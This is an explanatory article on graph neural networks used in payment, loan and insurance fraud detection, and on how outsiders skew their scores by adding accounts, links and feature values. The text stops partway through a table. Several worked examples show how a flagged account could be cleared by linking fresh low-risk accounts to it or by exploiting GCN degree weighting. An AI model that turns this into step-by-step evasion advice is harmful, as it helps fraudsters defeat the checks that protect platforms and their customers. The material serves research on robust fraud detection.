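# Graph neural networks on graphs built from user data, and how added accounts, links and features manipulate them

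## How are raw records turned into a graph that a neural network can score?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that scores an item by combining the item's attributes with those of the items connected to it. The item may be a bank account, an insurance claim, a patient, a molecule or a computer on a company network. Payment firms use GNNs to find fraudulent accounts, medical researchers use them to predict diseases and the effects of drugs, and network defenders use them to detect hostile traffic. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveyed twelve fields and described GNNs as the default model for data that include relations between things.

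Most of these users start with payments, orders, claims or log lines, and an engineer writes rules that turn those records into a graph for a GNN to score. Customers and claimants create many of the records by doing business, so they also create parts of the graph, and a dishonest customer can use that to shift a score.

### Nodes, edges and features

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a payment graph, the nodes might be accounts and the edges transfers between them. Each node has features, a list of numbers such as the account's age in days and its number of payments last month. Edges can also have features, such as an amount or a date. Graphs with several types of node, such as users and devices, are called heterogeneous.

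GNNs can make predictions about nodes, edges or whole graphs. Node prediction gives each node a label or a score, such as whether an account is fraudulent. Edge prediction scores a pair of nodes, such as whether a drug acts on a protein. Graph prediction gives one answer for a whole structure, such as whether a molecule is toxic. All three use the same method until the last step. To score an edge, a model commonly multiplies the final vectors of its two nodes together and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To score a whole graph, it first combines all the node vectors into one by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The fraud systems described below score nodes or orders.

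### Message passing

Nearly every GNN works by message passing, a step in which each node gathers its neighbours' vectors and updates its own. Write h(v) for the current vector of node v, which starts out as the node's features, N(v) for the set of its neighbours, and e(u,v) for the features of the edge between u and v. In the general form that Bahi gives, one round computes a new vector h′(v):

```
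h′(v) = UPDATE( h(v), AGGREGATE{ MESSAGE( h(u), h(v), e(u,v) ) : u in N(v) } )
```

MESSAGE turns each neighbour's vector into a contribution, AGGREGATE pools the contributions, and UPDATE combines the result with the node's own vector. Suppose each account's only feature is a risk value, and one round averages a node's value with those of its neighbours. An account with risk 0.2 and three neighbours at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 then gets a new value of 0.65. Real models use long vectors and learn the functions from labelled examples, but they also move a node's vector closer to those of its neighbours.

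A second round repeats the step with the new vectors, so each node also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours. After L rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within L links of it and nothing further away. A node's neighbours have no inherent order, so the pooling must not depend on one, which is why sums, means and maxima are the most common choices. A sum reflects how many neighbours there are, a mean discards that count, and a maximum keeps only the largest value in each position.

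*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme. Three designs recur in research on attacks. The graph convolutional network (GCN), from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), takes a weighted average of the vectors of a node and its neighbours, with weights fixed by how many links each has, and then applies a learned transformation. GraphSAGE, introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), takes a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, summarises their vectors and appends the summary to the node's own vector. The graph attention network (GAT), introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

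Averaging over neighbours helps most when linked nodes tend to be alike, a tendency called homophily (the opposite is heterophily). On a homophilous graph, a few labelled nodes can help classify many others, because their labels are informative about the nodes around them. Fraud fits this assumption less well, since a fraudster deals mostly with honest people and averaging mixes the fraudster's features into those of honest people. In *Grad*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on WeChat Pay, the payment service of the Chinese company Tencent. By their measure, fraudsters there were 83.2% similar to honest users, compared with 41.8% in an Amazon dataset that researchers often use to test fraud detectors.

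The effect shows in their larger test, on 441,640 users. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen fraudster gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest user; 50 is guessing. A plain GCN reached 76.02, while an ordinary neural network that ignored the edges reached 83.45. So a graph can make a detector worse if the model averages indiscriminately. GraphSAGE reached 86.21, and one plausible reason is that it keeps a node's own vector separate from the summary of its neighbours.

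Live systems also need to score nodes that arrive after training. Many older methods learned a separate vector for every node in one fixed graph, a setting researchers call transductive, so a new node had no vector until someone ran more training. An inductive model instead learns the functions in the formula and can apply them to any node that has features and links, including nodes unseen in training. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for this purpose, arguing that production systems work on changing graphs and constantly encounter new users and posts. An account opened in the morning can therefore have a score by evening, computed from the links it has made so far.

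### One order, from record to decision

The Chinese retail platform Meituan has published an unusually explicit account of the whole pipeline in *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes the GNN it uses against promotion abuse. In this abuse, organised groups buy up subsidised goods to resell, or fake sales to collect cashback. Meituan has more than 470 million users and loses an estimated $10 million a year to it. In an invented example, a customer buys cooking oil on a Tuesday at a promotional price, through a link from a group chat, for collection at a neighbourhood store.

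The platform first writes a record containing the account, product, price and quantity, along with eight fields of context: order location, shared link, delivery details, retail store, group chat, promotion, coupon, and any sales incentive for the dealer.

The platform next matches identities by working out which entries in different records refer to the same thing. It uses the account number to identify who placed an order, as far as it can know. Two phones in one building rarely report identical coordinates, so the platform replaces coordinates with the code of a small map cell. One person may still hold several accounts. Li and colleagues assume that fraudsters can open several accounts and use several devices, and each of those accounts enters the graph as a separate individual.

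Each account then becomes a node, and orders are used only to create edges. An edge joins two accounts if they bought the same product on the same day and their orders share a value in at least one of the eight fields. Our customer now has links to other people who bought oil that Tuesday under the same promotion, most of them strangers. Two weeks of data from selected regions produced a graph with 5.7 million users and about 29 million edges, 15.8 million of them from shared promotions.

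With so many accidental links, the features have to separate acquaintance from coincidence. Li and colleagues give every node the same starting features, all ones, because purchase statistics shift with each new promotion. The information sits on the edges. For each field, the strength of the tie between accounts i and j is

```
w = together(i,j) / m × 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),   where m = max( count(i), count(j) )
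```

Here count(i) is how often account i appears in that field during the time window, and together(i,j) is how often both accounts appear with the same value on the same day. If our customer used the store five times, and another customer used it four times, always on days when our customer did too, the tie is 4/5 × 0.993, or about 0.79. The last factor discounts thin evidence, but only for very small counts. Two accounts that each appear once, and do so together, still get a tie of 0.73. Li and colleagues want 80 coincidences out of 100 to count for more than 8 out of 10, but at their default setting the two ties differ by less than 0.0001.

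One method multiplies each tie strength by a learned vector for that type of relation. The technique that produces these vectors also learns one for every user, but the method discards the user vectors. It has to be inductive, meaning that it must handle accounts that arrive after training, and those accounts would not have a user vector.

The model pools each account's neighbours with learned weights and passes the result to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. Each account's score is its rebuilding error. Most accounts are normal, so the autoencoder rebuilds normal patterns well, and a large error marks an account as unusual. The list of suspected fraudsters consists of the 1.2% of accounts with the largest errors, called seeds, and the accounts with strong enough ties to a seed.

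When the customer next places an order, the platform checks whether the account is on the list. It then applies hand-written rules based on the amounts and frequency of purchases to decide whether to approve the order, restrict the discount or block the transaction. Since the daily run uses the previous week's transactions, an oil purchase on Tuesday can affect what happens on Thursday to the same customer and to the strangers who now share an edge with that customer.

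*Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the credit-risk system of Weixin Pay (Weixin is WeChat's name in China). The graph's nodes are users and risk events, such as a suspicious attempt to turn credit into cash. When a user triggers an event, the system connects the two with an edge weighted by how serious the event is. It updates the graph daily. Users never link directly to each other, so information passes between them through events they share. This takes two rounds of message passing, which is the number the model uses.

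### Systems in use and what they report

Liu and colleagues used 845 million behaviour records from about 498 million users, covering January 2024 to March 2025. About 88% of the users had no label because their credit history was too short. After training, the model scores a million users in under three seconds. Users it rates as risky with high confidence face immediate intervention, and those in the middle go on a watchlist.

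For 30 days Tencent sent half of the traffic to the new model and half to the existing ones. Liu and colleagues report the KS statistic, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of risky and normal users who fall on one side of the score cut-off that best separates the two groups. Overall the new model scored slightly higher than the better of two older models, 63.16 against 62.86. It scored 28.37 against 25.60 among inactive users, whose own payments reveal little, but slightly lower among active users, 55.09 against 55.59. This is what we would expect if links to others mostly make up for a thin personal record. However, Liu and colleagues describe the older models only as "incumbent", so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit comes from having a graph and how much from a better model.

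Yang and colleagues built Grad to counter the camouflage described above. It generates additional links between users who look alike, which restores some homophily. In an online test on WeChat Pay, it reached an AUC of 93.31, against 80.30 and 77.99 for the two graph models already running there. In WeChat Pay's system, blacklists and fixed rules block the obvious cases immediately, the graph model examines the users who pass, and human experts confirm the high-risk ones. Their verdicts are added to the historical data used to build the next version of the model.

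Li and colleagues ran PromoGuardian in production at Meituan for a week in November 2024. On an average day, it flagged 37,517 fraudsters with a precision (the share of flagged accounts that counted as fraudsters) of 93.15%. This led the platform to block 72,734 transactions a day and avoid $27,945 in daily losses. Under the same conditions, GraphSAGE had a precision of 46%. Live traffic has no ground truth, so precision here measures agreement with Meituan's hand-written risk rules. The avoided losses would come to $10.2 million over a year, which is roughly the whole estimated loss from this type of fraud, so either that week was busy or the estimate is low.

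A GNN can also screen transactions before they go through. The Indian shopping platform Meesho uses one, together with a model of each customer's sequence of actions, to catch abusive cash-on-delivery orders, which the company has to ship out and then take back. Y, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *TRUST* that the system handles millions of transactions a day, at about 25 milliseconds each.

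### What the graph adds

The natural comparison is with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees and scores each row of a table on its own. At Meesho, the combined system beat a strong XGBoost model by about 9.6 percentage points of precision on live orders, though an unknown part of that gain came from the sequence model. The offline tests at Weixin Pay isolate the graph's effect better. They cover users who had committed fraud by 31 December 2024 and users who looked normal on that date but turned fraudulent within 90 days.

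| Model | KS, current fraud | AUC, current fraud | KS, next 90 days | AUC, next 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no graph | 48.12 | 80.85 | 23.72 | 66.14 |
| GNN on the whole graph | 51.96 | 81.02 | 25.13 | 65.93 |
| Same GNN, graph cut into random pieces | 42.46 | 76.51 | 20.61 | 63.23 |
| Same GNN, overlapping pieces (the new system) | 52.96 | 81.57 | 26.47 | 65.72 |

The graph improves KS, and the gap was wider three months later, when the new system scored 52.27 and XGBoost 44.87. The graph adds less than one point of AUC for current fraud, and XGBoost is marginally ahead for future fraud. A GNN that relies on links does badly when the links change, as the third row shows. To train on several machines, engineers can split the users at random and drop every edge between the pieces. The model and the user features stay the same, but KS falls by more than nine points, to well below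 that of the model that never had a graph.

Meituan's experience shows why a firm might want both methods. In its fraud cases, 82% of the people had also made legitimate purchases in the past month, so their individual records looked unremarkable. They were detectable by how much they shared with other users. Three quarters of the fraudsters' connections ran through more than two of the eight fields at once, while 61% of normal users' connections ran through only one. Of the fraudsters PromoGuardian missed, 85% belonged to groups of fewer than ten. Meituan's existing XGBoost models, which use 239 statistics about each user's own purchases, could catch them.

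Using the graph does not require a GNN. For over two years, the payment company Alipay has run a system that computes readable statistics about the accounts around a user, such as the share of known fraudsters among accounts two links away, and feeds them to a tree-based model much like XGBoost. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GraphFAS* that regulators and risk analysts can check these statistics but not the internal vectors of a GNN. On three sets of Alipay transactions, their method also beat a GNN designed for industrial use, with an AUC of 86.26 against 80.12 on the smallest. Much of the value seems to come from the neighbours' data, whichever model uses it. The statistics still depend on who links to whom, so giving up the GNN would not by itself protect a firm against people who create links to manipulate its scores.

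### The vocabulary of attacks

Evasion means manipulating the graph that a trained model uses to make predictions. The model's parameters stay fixed and only its input changes, as when our oil buyer places a few extra orders to look less like a member of a group. Poisoning means manipulating the graph or labels used to train a model. This changes the parameters, and the harm can extend to accounts that the attacker never touched. If a platform retrains every week on last week's records, the same fake orders can cause both.

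Node injection adds new nodes, with their features and edges, without changing the existing graph. A common example is opening accounts and trading with them. Edge injection adds links between nodes, usually by creating new interactions. Graph modification changes or deletes what already exists, which usually requires access to other people's accounts or to the database.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters and the graph. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs, such as whether an order went through. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, which papers define differently; often it is the graph and some of the labels but not the parameters. An attacker without the parameters can train a surrogate model to stand in for the target, design the attack against the surrogate, and hope it also works on the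 target.

Experiments give the attacker a budget, which limits how many nodes or edges the attacker may add or how many features they may change. A budget stated as a percentage can be misleading because the number it allows grows with the graph. Cora, a small network of scientific papers that researchers have long used as a test case, has 2,708 nodes, so a 1% budget allows 27 fake ones. At Weixin Pay, 1% of the users would be almost five million accounts.

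## Why can outsiders change these graphs?

Outsiders can change a company's graph because the company builds it from records they supply. If a platform turns orders into edges, anyone who can place an order can add an edge without breaking into its systems. By default, customers of these services have some write access, the computer security term for permission to change data.

On a loan platform, applicants can supply both the features and the edges of the graph. *DGraph* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a graph of 3.7 million users of Finvolution, a Chinese company that connects borrowers with lenders. An applicant registers with a phone number, fills in as much of a personal profile as they like, and names at least one emergency contact. The profile becomes the node's 17 features. If the contact's number belongs to another user, an edge runs from the applicant to that user,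 with no other requirement on the contact. The company supplies the label, which is whether the borrower repaid.

Some of the differences between fraudsters and normal borrowers in this graph come from what people typed into the form. Normal borrowers have 1.73 outgoing edges on average, and fraudsters have 0.75. Among normal borrowers, 41.8% filled in every profile field, compared with 19.0% of fraudsters. A model can learn from both differences, but applicants control both. As far as anyone knows, these fraudsters weren't trying to fool a GNN, so the gaps might shrink if they were.

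### Three conditions

The ability to change a graph helps a manipulator most when new accounts are easy to create, one party can add a link alone, and a node's score depends on how other nodes behave.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave its name to attacks in which one party poses as many. It studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers cooperate without a central operator. If such a network makes each newcomer prove that it has some resource, such as computing power, someone with ten times the minimum can pass as ten newcomers. If the network tests newcomers at different times, one computer can pass as any number of them by retaking the test under other names. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If five members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with five false members can admit as many more as they like.

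Douceur's result applies where no central authority certifies identities. A bank can act as that authority by asking for a passport, so its number of false accounts depends on how much it will spend on checks and how much inconvenience it will impose on honest customers. Many platforms only require a code sent to a phone. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past this step. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. They also tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, and found that one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

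Prices are low partly because a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover its cost from the most popular apps and sell the remaining verifications cheaply. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines the more general question of what each additional identity actually costs an attacker when a system demands some resource for each. Allowing only one account per phone number stops people from reusing a number within a platform, but not on other platforms.

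An attacker's new accounts can attract distrust because they are new. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that when pseudonyms are easy to create, a community has to distrust newcomers. This also disadvantages honest newcomers. To get around the distrust, an attacker spends time letting accounts age and build up a history before using them.

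*One-sided links.* *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) uses a graph of Yelp reviews in its experiments, with a node for each review. The graph links two reviews if the same user wrote them, if they give the same product the same star rating, or if they were posted for the same product in the same month. Anyone who posts a review may therefore acquire links to strangers' reviews without those strangers' consent. These rules create many links, about 168 for the average review.

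Unlike a Yelp review, a friendship link requires the other person to accept. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, argue that a fake account can easily copy a real one's profile but has little control over its position in the graph. Its rejected friend requests can also expose it early. By contrast, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, assume that people on social networks tend to accept requests from strangers because they want influence. How readily people accept such requests probably differs between networks. Payments are more like reviews than friendships, because the recipient usually doesn't have to approve them.

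If a model scores each account only on its own record, adding an account doesn't change the other scores. In a graph neural network it can, because message passing mixes the new account's features into its neighbours' vectors (the amount is calculated in the next section). A person can use this to improve their own score or to change someone else's. Sun and colleagues give an example of the second, in which attackers alter the risk levels of real users on a financial platform.

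A company can make the first two conditions harder to meet. If new accounts are not easy to create, attackers are limited to links between accounts they already hold, and if both sides must approve a link, they need accomplices or willing strangers. The dependence of one account's prediction on other accounts is harder to remove, since it is the reason for using a GNN.

### Who can write what

How much an outsider can write, and at what price, varies by field:

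| Data | Who can add a node, edge or feature value | Whose consent it needs | What it costs | What the attacker cannot delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Customers: a node by registering, an edge by paying, features through profiles, amounts and timing | The platform's, at sign-up; usually nobody's for a payment | From cents for a phone check to much more where ID is compulsory; fees and money to move around | Completed payments; other people's accounts and links |
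| Insurance claims | Claimants: a node by filing a claim; edges follow from the insurer's rules; doctors supply diagnoses | A doctor's or agent's, for a false diagnosis | A policy, the accomplice's share and the risk of prosecution | Earlier claims; records held by hospitals |
| Biomedical literature | Authors: nodes and edges through statements and references that software extracts from papers | Editors' and reviewers'; for a preprint, only basic screening | The work of writing a paper, and sometimes a publication fee | Other authors' papers; their own, unless the journal retracts them |
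| Network traffic | Anyone who controls a machine on the network: edges, features and some nodes by sending data | Nobody's, unless a filter blocks the traffic | As little as one packet, once they have the machine | Traffic records already collected |

The attack in the insurance row involves the most people. Choi and colleagues obtained a graph of 122,792 claims from an insurer, whose experts had decided which relationships between claims should count as edges. The company asked them not to disclose further details. In their scenario, fraudsters work with doctors or insurance agents to obtain fake diagnoses, so a claimant can file a claim alone but needs a professional's help to falsify the diagnosis. The features are also discrete, which limits the values an attacker can choose. Choi and colleagues give this as a reason why these data were difficult for every attack they tested.

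Editors and reviewers do not reliably catch fabricated references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, that flagged thousands of suspected fabrications. In one paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The flagged references combine a plausible but nonexistent title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, so a program that matches references by identifier would add an edge to the unrelated paper. Careless use of language models is a more likely explanation than sabotage, but deliberately fabricated references would go through the same editorial checks.

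For the traffic row, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, assume that the attacker already controls at least one computer inside a company but can't reach the detector, the program that builds the graph, or the device that summarises traffic into records. The attacker can still add edges to the graph, since a single packet is enough to produce a record and each record becomes an edge. Venturi and colleagues rule out deleting records because that would require access to some of the best-protected machines in the network.

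### Why adding is easier than changing

Much of the early research on attacking GNNs assumed that the attacker could change links anywhere in the graph. Sun and colleagues objected that the attacker would have to breach the database or persuade users to change their links, whereas anyone can sign up for accounts and send requests. In *Camouflaged Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2022) likewise consider registering fake accounts much cheaper than hacking a server or real accounts.

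Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, put the distinction in mathematical form. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two existing nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and let X hold their features. After node injection the tables become

```
A′ = [ A    B ]        X′ = [ X ]
     [ Bᵀ   C ]             [ F ]
```

where B records links between old and new nodes (Bᵀ is the same table turned on its side), C records links among the new nodes, and F holds the new nodes' features. A and X stay as they were. Graph modification changes A or X. The budget limits the number of new nodes and the number of links each may have, and the new features must stay within the range of values already in the graph.

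Chen and colleagues also proved that injection can do at least as much harm as modification on an equal or smaller budget, given a simplified GNN and no defence. Wherever a modification attack would add an edge between nodes u and v, an injection attack can place a new node w between them and choose its features so that the prediction for u changes by the same amount. The attacker can then adjust w's features to do more damage. This usually makes w less similar to u, so a defence that drops links between dissimilar nodes can disconnect w from u. The proof also assumes that adding a node uses no more of the budget than changing an edge, although in a payment system the attacker would have to open an account for w and link it to both u and v.

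This formal distinction doesn't quite match what outsiders can do. A payment between two existing accounts changes A, so Chen and colleagues would class it as modification, yet the payer can make it in seconds. Account holders can also change their own row of X by spending differently. An entry in B falls on the other side of the distinction, but it may need the consent of a stranger, who can refuse. A more useful distinction is whether a person can set an entry through their own actions. People can often add a node or an edge from their own account, but they can almost never delete someone else's edge.

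The case for injection weakens further where the operator checks identities properly, because each added node then needs a real person or a forged document. It is even weaker for hospital data, because staff enter the diagnoses and test results, so an outsider would have to deceive a clinician or recruit someone with access to the records. An employee who can add a false record can probably also alter a true one, and injection would then have no advantage over changing existing records.

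Jiang and colleagues note that injected nodes often differ so much from real ones that a simple outlier detector can screen them out. In their own attack, they therefore give the fakes about as many links as real nodes and similarly distributed features, and they keep the number of fakes below 1% of the graph.

### From altered numbers to real payments

A researcher running an experiment can change a feature from 0.2 to 0.7 directly, but a customer has to do something that makes the platform compute 0.7. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call real objects the problem space and the numbers that represent them the feature space. They worked mainly on Android malware, but their framework also applies to payments.

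Features can't simply be converted back into records, because many different payment histories have an average payment of $43, and none has both an average of $43 and zero payments. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a real attack must satisfy. Suppose a thief needs to move $9,000 from one account to another without the bank's model flagging either.

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker is able to make. The thief can send more payments, split the $9,000 or wait a week, but can't erase last month's transfers from the bank's ledger.
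- **Preserved semantics** means that the change must leave the original purpose intact. The $9,000 still has to arrive. If the thief gets a clean score by sending only $50, the attack has failed.
- **Plausibility** means that the result must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Forty one-cent payments to strangers at three in the morning would create forty links and probably a phone call from the bank.
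- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change must survive whatever happens to the data before the model receives them. If the bank leaves out transfers under a dollar when it builds the graph, the forty links never appear.

Real actions also have by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If x is the original list of features, δ the change the attacker wants and η the by-products, the model receives x + δ + η. A payment made only to gain a respectable neighbour also lowers the balance, raises the payment count and changes the average amount. These by-products may help or hurt the attacker, who often can't calculate them in advance. In a graph, they also change the recipient's record, and a second round of message passing can carry them back to the sender.

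Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a successful attack exists in feature space, under realistic limits on the features. The reverse is true if the attacker can turn every permitted feature change into real actions, which is rarely possible with payments. An experiment that edits feature values directly can therefore show that a model is fragile without showing that any customer could exploit it.

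### How construction choices widen or narrow access

The engineers who write the rules for building a graph also decide, perhaps without meaning to, what outsiders can change in it. One rule sets what counts as a node, and *TGTOD* (2024) describes two financial graphs that differ on this. In DGraph, a node is a user, so adding one takes a new account. In Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin payments, a node is a transaction, so a single payment adds one without a new identity. Elliptic's edges are harder to create at will because they follow the flow of money from one transaction to the next.

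Designers of network graphs face a similar choice. Some detectors create a node for every combination of a computer's address and a port, a numbered channel that programs use to communicate. Venturi and colleagues point out that traffic to an unused port then creates a new node. Using one node per computer would prevent this, but it would also combine all the programs that run on each machine. Payment firms face the same trade-off when they consider merging accounts that use the same device. Merging would reduce a fraudster's ten accounts to one node, but it would also combine the accounts of family members who share a tablet.

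Graphs differ in how much evidence they require for an edge. Choi and colleagues built a graph of news articles by linking two articles when several users had tweeted both. They then kept only the strongest 5% of links, plus any needed for the graph to stay connected, so one fake account could add very little. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues left emergency contacts who aren't users out of DGraph. As a result, an invented name with an unregistered number creates no edge. The researchers also kept only one connected part of the network, so a cluster of fake accounts linked only to each other would be left out.

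Designers make the same kind of choice about features. Meituan's fraud detector starts every account with identical features, so customers can't improve theirs by editing a profile, but they can still change the graph's edges by shopping.

Finally, the platform has to decide how long to keep each edge. Meituan's daily run uses the previous week's transactions, so an attacker who buys something to create a helpful link has to keep paying to maintain it. But incriminating links expire on the same schedule, so a fraudster who can't delete a purchase can wait a week for it to drop out. A platform that keeps every edge forever retains the incriminating purchase, but it also lets a single well-chosen payment influence scores for years.

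## How does one added neighbour change a prediction?

An added neighbour changes a prediction by adding its own features to the pool and, usually, by making the features already there count for less. A small invented model shows both effects.

Suppose a payment firm gives each account a risk value between 0 and 1, based on the account's own record. An account's score is half its own risk plus half the mean risk of its neighbours, and the firm flags scores of 0.5 or above. One account has a risk of 0.6 and four neighbours with risks of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The neighbours' mean risk is 0.6, so the score is also 0.6, and the firm flags the account.

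The owner now opens k new accounts with spotless records, each with a risk of 0, and sends each of them a payment. The neighbours' risks still add up to 2.4, but there are now 4 + k neighbours:

```
score = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 2.4 / (4 + k) = 0.3 + 1.2 / (4 + k)
```

One new neighbour lowers the score to 0.54. Two lower it to exactly 0.5, which the firm still flags. Three lower it to 0.47, so the owner has cleared the account without changing its links to risky neighbours.

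This method cannot lower the score below 0.3, because the account's own half of the score stays fixed. If the account's own risk were 1, that half alone would be 0.5, and no number of zero-risk neighbours could clear the account. But a firm uses a graph mainly to catch people whose own records look ordinary, and their scores depend most on their neighbours.

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, write the change in a node's pooled value as the sum of two terms:

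```
change = Σ (change in weight × value), over old neighbours
       + Σ (weight × value), over new neighbours
```

The first term is dilution. Adding one neighbour lowers the weight of each old neighbour from 1/4 to 1/5, so their contribution to the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.48. The second term is zero here because the new neighbour's risk is zero.

Zou and colleagues also proved that the weakness is general. For any model whose predictions depend on the edges but not on how the nodes are numbered, there is some graph in which adding nodes changes one of the model's predictions. The proof doesn't establish how many nodes this takes or whether a customer could create them.

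### Why accounts with few links are easier to move

Suppose the account had 40 neighbours with the same mean risk of 0.6. The score would then be 0.3 + 12/(40 + k), and the owner would need 21 new neighbours to clear the account. In this model, the additions must number more than half the existing neighbours. An account with a single neighbour needs one addition, and one with 168 links, the average for the Yelp reviews described earlier, needs 85. New accounts and occasional customers have few links, so changing their predictions takes the fewest additions, whether the aim is to clear them or to incriminate them.

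Experiments on real models show the same tendency. *Cluster Attack* (2021) tested a method that could add four fake nodes for each group of victims, and reports that it generally succeeded less often against victims with more neighbours. The paper conjectures that dilution is the reason. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) searched for the smallest number of edge changes that would flip each prediction, and found that this number rises with the node's degree (its number of neighbours).

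Extra links protect an account only if the number of changes an attacker can make doesn't grow with them. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) allowed the attacker two more changes than the target had neighbours. The model then correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and only 5% of those with 100 or more.

The choice of targets therefore affects how vulnerable a model appears. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), measured attack performance was 9.8% lower on average when testers considered degree in choosing targets than when they chose at random. An auditor who tests a fraud detector on random accounts would do well to report results separately for accounts with few links and accounts with many.

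### What the new account's features add

So far the new accounts have only diluted the old ones. If the firm's software accepted any number as a risk value, a single new neighbour with a risk of −0.5 would be enough:

```
score = 0.3 + 0.5 × (2.4 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.49
```

Having many neighbours doesn't prevent this. If an account has 40, adding one with a value below −7.6 still clears it. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem using the breakdown point, a statistical measure of the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. For a mean of n values it is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible, because one added value is always enough if nothing limits its size. Aggregation rules such as the median tolerate a far larger fraction of bad inputs, and a later section covers them as defences.

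A range check rejects any feature value outside the permitted limits, so attack experiments usually keep new features within the existing range.

With that restriction, one new neighbour can only bring our account down to 0.54. Yet Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) kept to the existing range in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* and still got a GCN to misclassify almost every target by adding one node with one edge. The GCN misclassified 100% of targets on a graph from the discussion site Reddit, 98.60% on a graph of products bought together, and 94.98% on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers. They targeted every node in turn, so these rates include any nodes the model already got wrong.

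One likely reason for the difference is that real nodes have many features. Suppose a model multiplies each of 100 features, all equal to −1 or +1, by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. In an ordinary node, the results mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1 or −1. Someone who knows the weights can choose the features so that every result has the same sign, which makes the total 10 or −10. Each feature value still passes the range check, but the total is ten times as far from zero as an ordinary node's.

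Changing even one feature can flip a prediction. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, built a program that either finds a permitted change that flips a prediction or proves that none exists. They ran it on a GNN that uses mean aggregation to detect fraud in Amazon data, where one of the features is the length of a username. When they let only this feature vary, between 1 and 10 characters, the program found a change that flipped the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested. A range check would not catch a change to an ordinary length, such as seven letters.

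### How much weight a link receives

The example gives all neighbours equal weight, as GraphSAGE does when it uses the mean. A GCN multiplies the vector of neighbour u, on its way to node v, by

```
w(u,v) = 1 / √( d(u) × d(v) )
```

where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. The extra one is for a self-loop, a link from each node to itself that includes the node's own vector in the total.

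Once our account gains its fifth neighbour, its d is 6. A new account linked only to it has a d of 2, so its weight is 1/√12, or about 0.29. A large merchant with 99 neighbours, including our account, has a d of 100 and a weight of 1/√600, or about 0.04. The new account therefore counts about seven times as much as the merchant. It also counts more than our account's own features, which have a weight of 1/6, or about 0.17.

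The formula keeps hubs from dominating every neighbourhood they belong to, but it also gives more weight to nodes with few links, such as most new accounts. Someone who wants a GCN to classify their account as legitimate therefore gains little from buying at a popular shop and more from paying a new account that has no other contacts.

An attacker loses some of this advantage by giving the new account more links. With four links, which might look more natural, the new account's weight on our account falls to 0.18. If the attacker links one new account to 100 targets to avoid creating more accounts, its weight on a target like ours is about 0.04, no more than the merchant's.

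In a GCN too, the new account has less influence when our account has more neighbours. Suppose each of our account's original neighbours has nine links. The new account then supplies about 30% of the total weight. If our account had started with 40 such neighbours, the share would be about 5%. The weights in a GCN don't add up to one, so the firm's threshold of 0.5 would no longer apply, and a real model would have to learn its own.

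### Sum, maximum and attention

Replacing the mean with a sum or a maximum changes how an added neighbour can affect the prediction. The table applies each rule to the same account, with the account's own risk and the pooled value still given a weight of one half each. The last column assumes 40 neighbours with the same mix of risks.

| Pooling | Score with four neighbours | After adding one with risk 0 | After adding one with risk 1 | Change from adding one with risk 1 to 40 |
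|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.64 | +0.005 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | +0.50 |
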